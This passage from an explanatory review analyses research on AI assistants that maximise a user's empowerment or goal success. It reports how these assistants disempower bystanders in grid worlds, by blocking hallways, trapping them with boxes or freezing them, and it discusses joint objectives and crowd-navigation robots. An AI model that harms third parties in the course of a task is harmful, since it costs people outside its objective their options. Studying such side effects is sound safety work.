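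$$f\,\ell > (1-f)\,g.$$

If each harmful trade-off takes at least half a bit from the bystander and other situations give back at most a tenth of a bit, the bystander loses on average when more than one situation in six involves a trade-off. The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its premises that harmful trade-offs are frequent and that the gains elsewhere are too small to make up for them. How often real homes or hospitals meet those conditions is an empirical question.

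### How often it happened

The first version of the study tested four objectives in four hand-designed grids: empowerment, AvE's variance-based substitute for it, and two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures of choice. The assistant disempowered the bystander in every grid under every objective. The researchers had designed the grids to contain bottlenecks, so the results showed that this harm was possible but not how common it was.

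The later version tests 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids, at four levels of assistant capability. At the first two levels, the assistant has a body that takes up a cell and must be next to a box to move it. At the third, it has no body and can move boxes anywhere on the grid. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment, and the other, labelled "goal inference", tries to get the user to their goal.

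| Assistant's capability | Maximises the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 43% | 49% |
| Level 2 | 56% | 61% |
| Level 3 | 31% | 58% |
| Level 4 | 27% | 96% |

The percentages are the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The widely quoted 96% is for goal inference, and the figure for empowerment at the same level is 27%. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the first version has a different 96% figure that is for empowerment. In that version, Yang and colleagues moved the key and goals around one hand-designed grid to make 110 variations, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Those variations share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the 106 cases are closer to one repeated result than to 106 separate ones.

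The label "goal inference" is also misleading, because the program gives that assistant the user's goal. None of its harm therefore comes from guessing the goal wrong. It still disempowered the bystander more often than the empowerment maximiser did at every level, although the gaps at the first two levels are small enough that they could be due to chance. Harm to bystanders is therefore not specific to empowerment. Both objectives leave the bystander out, so both assistants can change the bystander's position without penalty.

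These percentages don't estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in an ordinary building, because the test layouts give the user a lot to gain from moving boxes and start the bystander with a clear path that can be blocked. The layout generator starts the user in a cell with few exits and puts boxes next to the user. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. A fairer sample would include layouts where only the bystander is stuck, or where nobody is.

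### How an assistant harms someone it isn't thinking about

The simplest way for an assistant to hinder a bystander is to stand in the wrong place. If the assistant has a body, neither the user nor the bystander can walk through it. When it gets out of the user's way by stopping on the bystander's goal, the bystander can't reach that goal.

An assistant can also create a bottleneck. In the first hand-designed grid, it pushes a box to the right to make room for the user, and the box blocks the hallway the bystander needs. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could pull the box back afterwards, but it never does, because its reward doesn't change when the hallway opens. In the four variations without disempowerment, the goal is in the hallway and the assistant can't push the box there.

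A box moved away from the user can also trap the bystander, and the assistant has no reason to free them. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and still harmed the bystander about as much, because it couldn't have undone its mistakes even if it had a reason to.

Freezing is the most direct method. The user and the bystander can't pass through each other, so a bystander moving toward their own goal can delay the user. An assistant rewarded when the user arrives can learn by trial and error that a frozen bystander stays out of the way. The assistant is not penalized for freezing, so even a small benefit to the user is enough to favor it. This probably explains the jump from 58% to 96% when the action became available.

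The empowerment maximiser had no incentive to freeze the bystander because of how the program estimates empowerment. It tries each of the user's possible first actions many times, lets everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and measures how much knowing the first action helps predict where the user ends up. The simulated bystander never walks purposefully into the corridor that the user needs, and typically ends up less than two cells from where they started. Freezing them therefore hardly changes the user's estimated empowerment.

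This is consistent with the lamp example, where A gained by immobilising B because B moved at random and was always close enough to knock the lamp. Most bystanders in the grid start too far away to disturb the user within three steps.

The low rate of 27% is therefore partly the result of a crude model. In one of the earlier hand-designed grids, the empowerment maximiser learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. Giving the assistant a longer horizon, or a better forecast of where people are going, might bring that incentive back. Better prediction usually improves an assistant, but here it could make the assistant more dangerous to everyone except its user.

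The first version describes its estimate as a lower bound on the user's effective empowerment. But the estimate assumes random actions instead of the user's own behaviour, so it is a lower bound on the user's empowerment. The assistant therefore gives some weight to options that the user never takes.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), an early conference paper, says in its abstract that such extensions let an assistant empower one person "without harming another", but the full results are less encouraging.

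Yang and colleagues tested the joint objective in the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than under the original objective, but the user earned significantly less. Both people still did better than with a random assistant in the one grid for which the paper reports that comparison.

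The 52% figure conflicts with an appendix to the first version, which lists 51 layouts in which the bystander gained and 55 in which it didn't. The gains were also small. In the group that gained, the bystander's empowerment ended 2.08% above its level with a random assistant, and in the other group it ended 0.59% below. The researchers sorted the layouts by outcome before testing each group, so a significant rise in the group that gained is not very informative. The comparison across all 106 layouts is better evidence, and the bystander clearly had more empowerment there under the joint objective than under the original one. The joint assistant therefore mostly stopped harming the bystander but did little else to help it.

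It isn't clear why the joint reward left the user worse off. If stepping aside helps the user as much as blocking the hallway does, an assistant that perfectly optimized the joint reward would step aside, and the user would lose nothing. The assistant may have given up some of the user's options to gain more for the bystander, or the joint reward may have been harder to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

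Trying different weights would help. Suppose the assistant maximises

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{user}} + w\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{bystander}}.$$

The joint objective tested here gives the bystander a weight of $w = 1$. When an assistant has two equally good ways to help the user, any positive $w$ makes it choose the harmless one. A small weight might therefore prevent the most pointless harm while helping the user almost as much, whereas a weight of 1 also makes the assistant work for the bystander. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes an adjustable weight for a related purpose. Its agents consider how their actions affect other agents' future welfare and ability to act, and the designer can set them anywhere from self-centred to selfless.

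But no weight in a sum guarantees that the bystander is safe. With $w = 1$, the assistant would take one bit of empowerment from the bystander to give the user 1.5. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total would penalise this more heavily when the bystander already has few options. Alternatively, the assistant could maximise the user's empowerment on the condition that the bystander's never falls below the reference level. This would forbid disempowerment as defined here, but how well it protected the bystander would depend on the choice of reference policy.

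Someone has to decide how much a user should give up for strangers. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user to protect others might be better aligned with society's values, but leave the question open. A nurse might reasonably accept a slower robot if it keeps the ward's corridors clear. But a robot that gave 19 other people on the ward the same weight as the nurse would be less useful to her or him, because the nurse would account for only a twentieth of the total weight.

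### Bystanders the assistant doesn't know, or who fight back

To calculate a bystander's empowerment, the assistant has to know that the bystander exists and what they can do. Yang and colleagues think this would be unrealistic with many bystanders. If the assistant's sensors don't detect someone in the next room, that person is left out of the calculation. If its model assumes that everyone can use the stairs, it will misjudge the options of a patient in a wheelchair. The people most likely to be left out or misjudged may also be those with the fewest options to lose.

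The simulated people are also unusually passive. In the later version, both follow a fixed path-planning program. They can find a new route around a box, but they can't ask the robot to move it, push the robot aside or complain to its owner. Real people could do all of this, which would prevent some of the harm. They could also learn to avoid the robot, and its behaviour would then look harmless even though they had given up part of the building.

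The size of the grids is a more basic limit. From the centre of an empty 5-by-5 grid, a person can reach 21 of the 25 cells within three steps, so a three-step horizon covers most of the world. In a hospital, three steps would cover only a small part of the building. With a longer horizon, the assistant might notice that a blocked hallway will later inconvenience its own user, but it would also detect more ways a bystander could get in the user's way. There seem to be no independent replications and no tests of the joint objective in a larger world.

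### Robots in crowds

The closest evidence from a more realistic setting comes from robots that move among pedestrians. Such a robot has its own destination and no user, so everyone it passes is a bystander.

van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to cross a space with five simulated people. Three quarters of the weight in its reward was on the people's empowerment, and the rest on reaching its destination without hitting or crowding anyone. They compared it with SARL, a navigation method trained without the empowerment term, and with a robot that the people couldn't see and therefore didn't react to.

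| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Robot's jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for people's empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.73 |

Jerk measures how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes. People took as long to cross with the empowerment robot as with the invisible robot, so the empowerment robot doesn't seem to have delayed them on average. It arrived only 3% later than SARL, which had learned that people would get out of its way and went almost straight to its goal. In one example, SARL arrived after 9.2 seconds, when two of the five people had reached their destinations. The empowerment robot waited for people to pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had reached theirs.

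This trade-off is much better than in the grids, probably because pedestrians and robots need the same space only briefly. Waiting for a pedestrian may delay a robot by two seconds, but a box left in a hallway continues to block the way.

Thirty people also tried the robots in a simulator, where each controlled one pedestrian and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot received the highest ratings. This is the only test with people that bears directly on bystanders' empowerment, and the pedestrian they controlled was a small figure on a screen. Van der Heiden and colleagues kept the number of people fixed and left crowds of changing size to future work.

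Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, use pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. They ran 500 simulated trials with each of four navigation methods. Empowerment fell as people converged on the middle of a circle and recovered as they moved apart. It fell further in denser crowds and gave early warning of crowding, while a standard discomfort measure stayed at zero until someone came too close. Average empowerment distinguished every pair of methods except SARL and ORCA, a hand-written method for avoiding collisions.

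Baddam and colleagues note that average empowerment can also be higher with less successful robots, because a collision ends the trial and the average leaves out the cramped moments that would have followed. One of their robots drives in a straight line whoever is in the way and reaches its destination in only 5% of trials, so its score means little without its collision record. The researchers call for studies with people to test whether the measure matches how pedestrians experience a robot.

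The effect on bystanders of AI systems already in use is mostly unmeasured. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for disempowerment of the user. They leave for future work how users might disempower other people through an AI, such as a colleague who receives an email that an assistant helped write.
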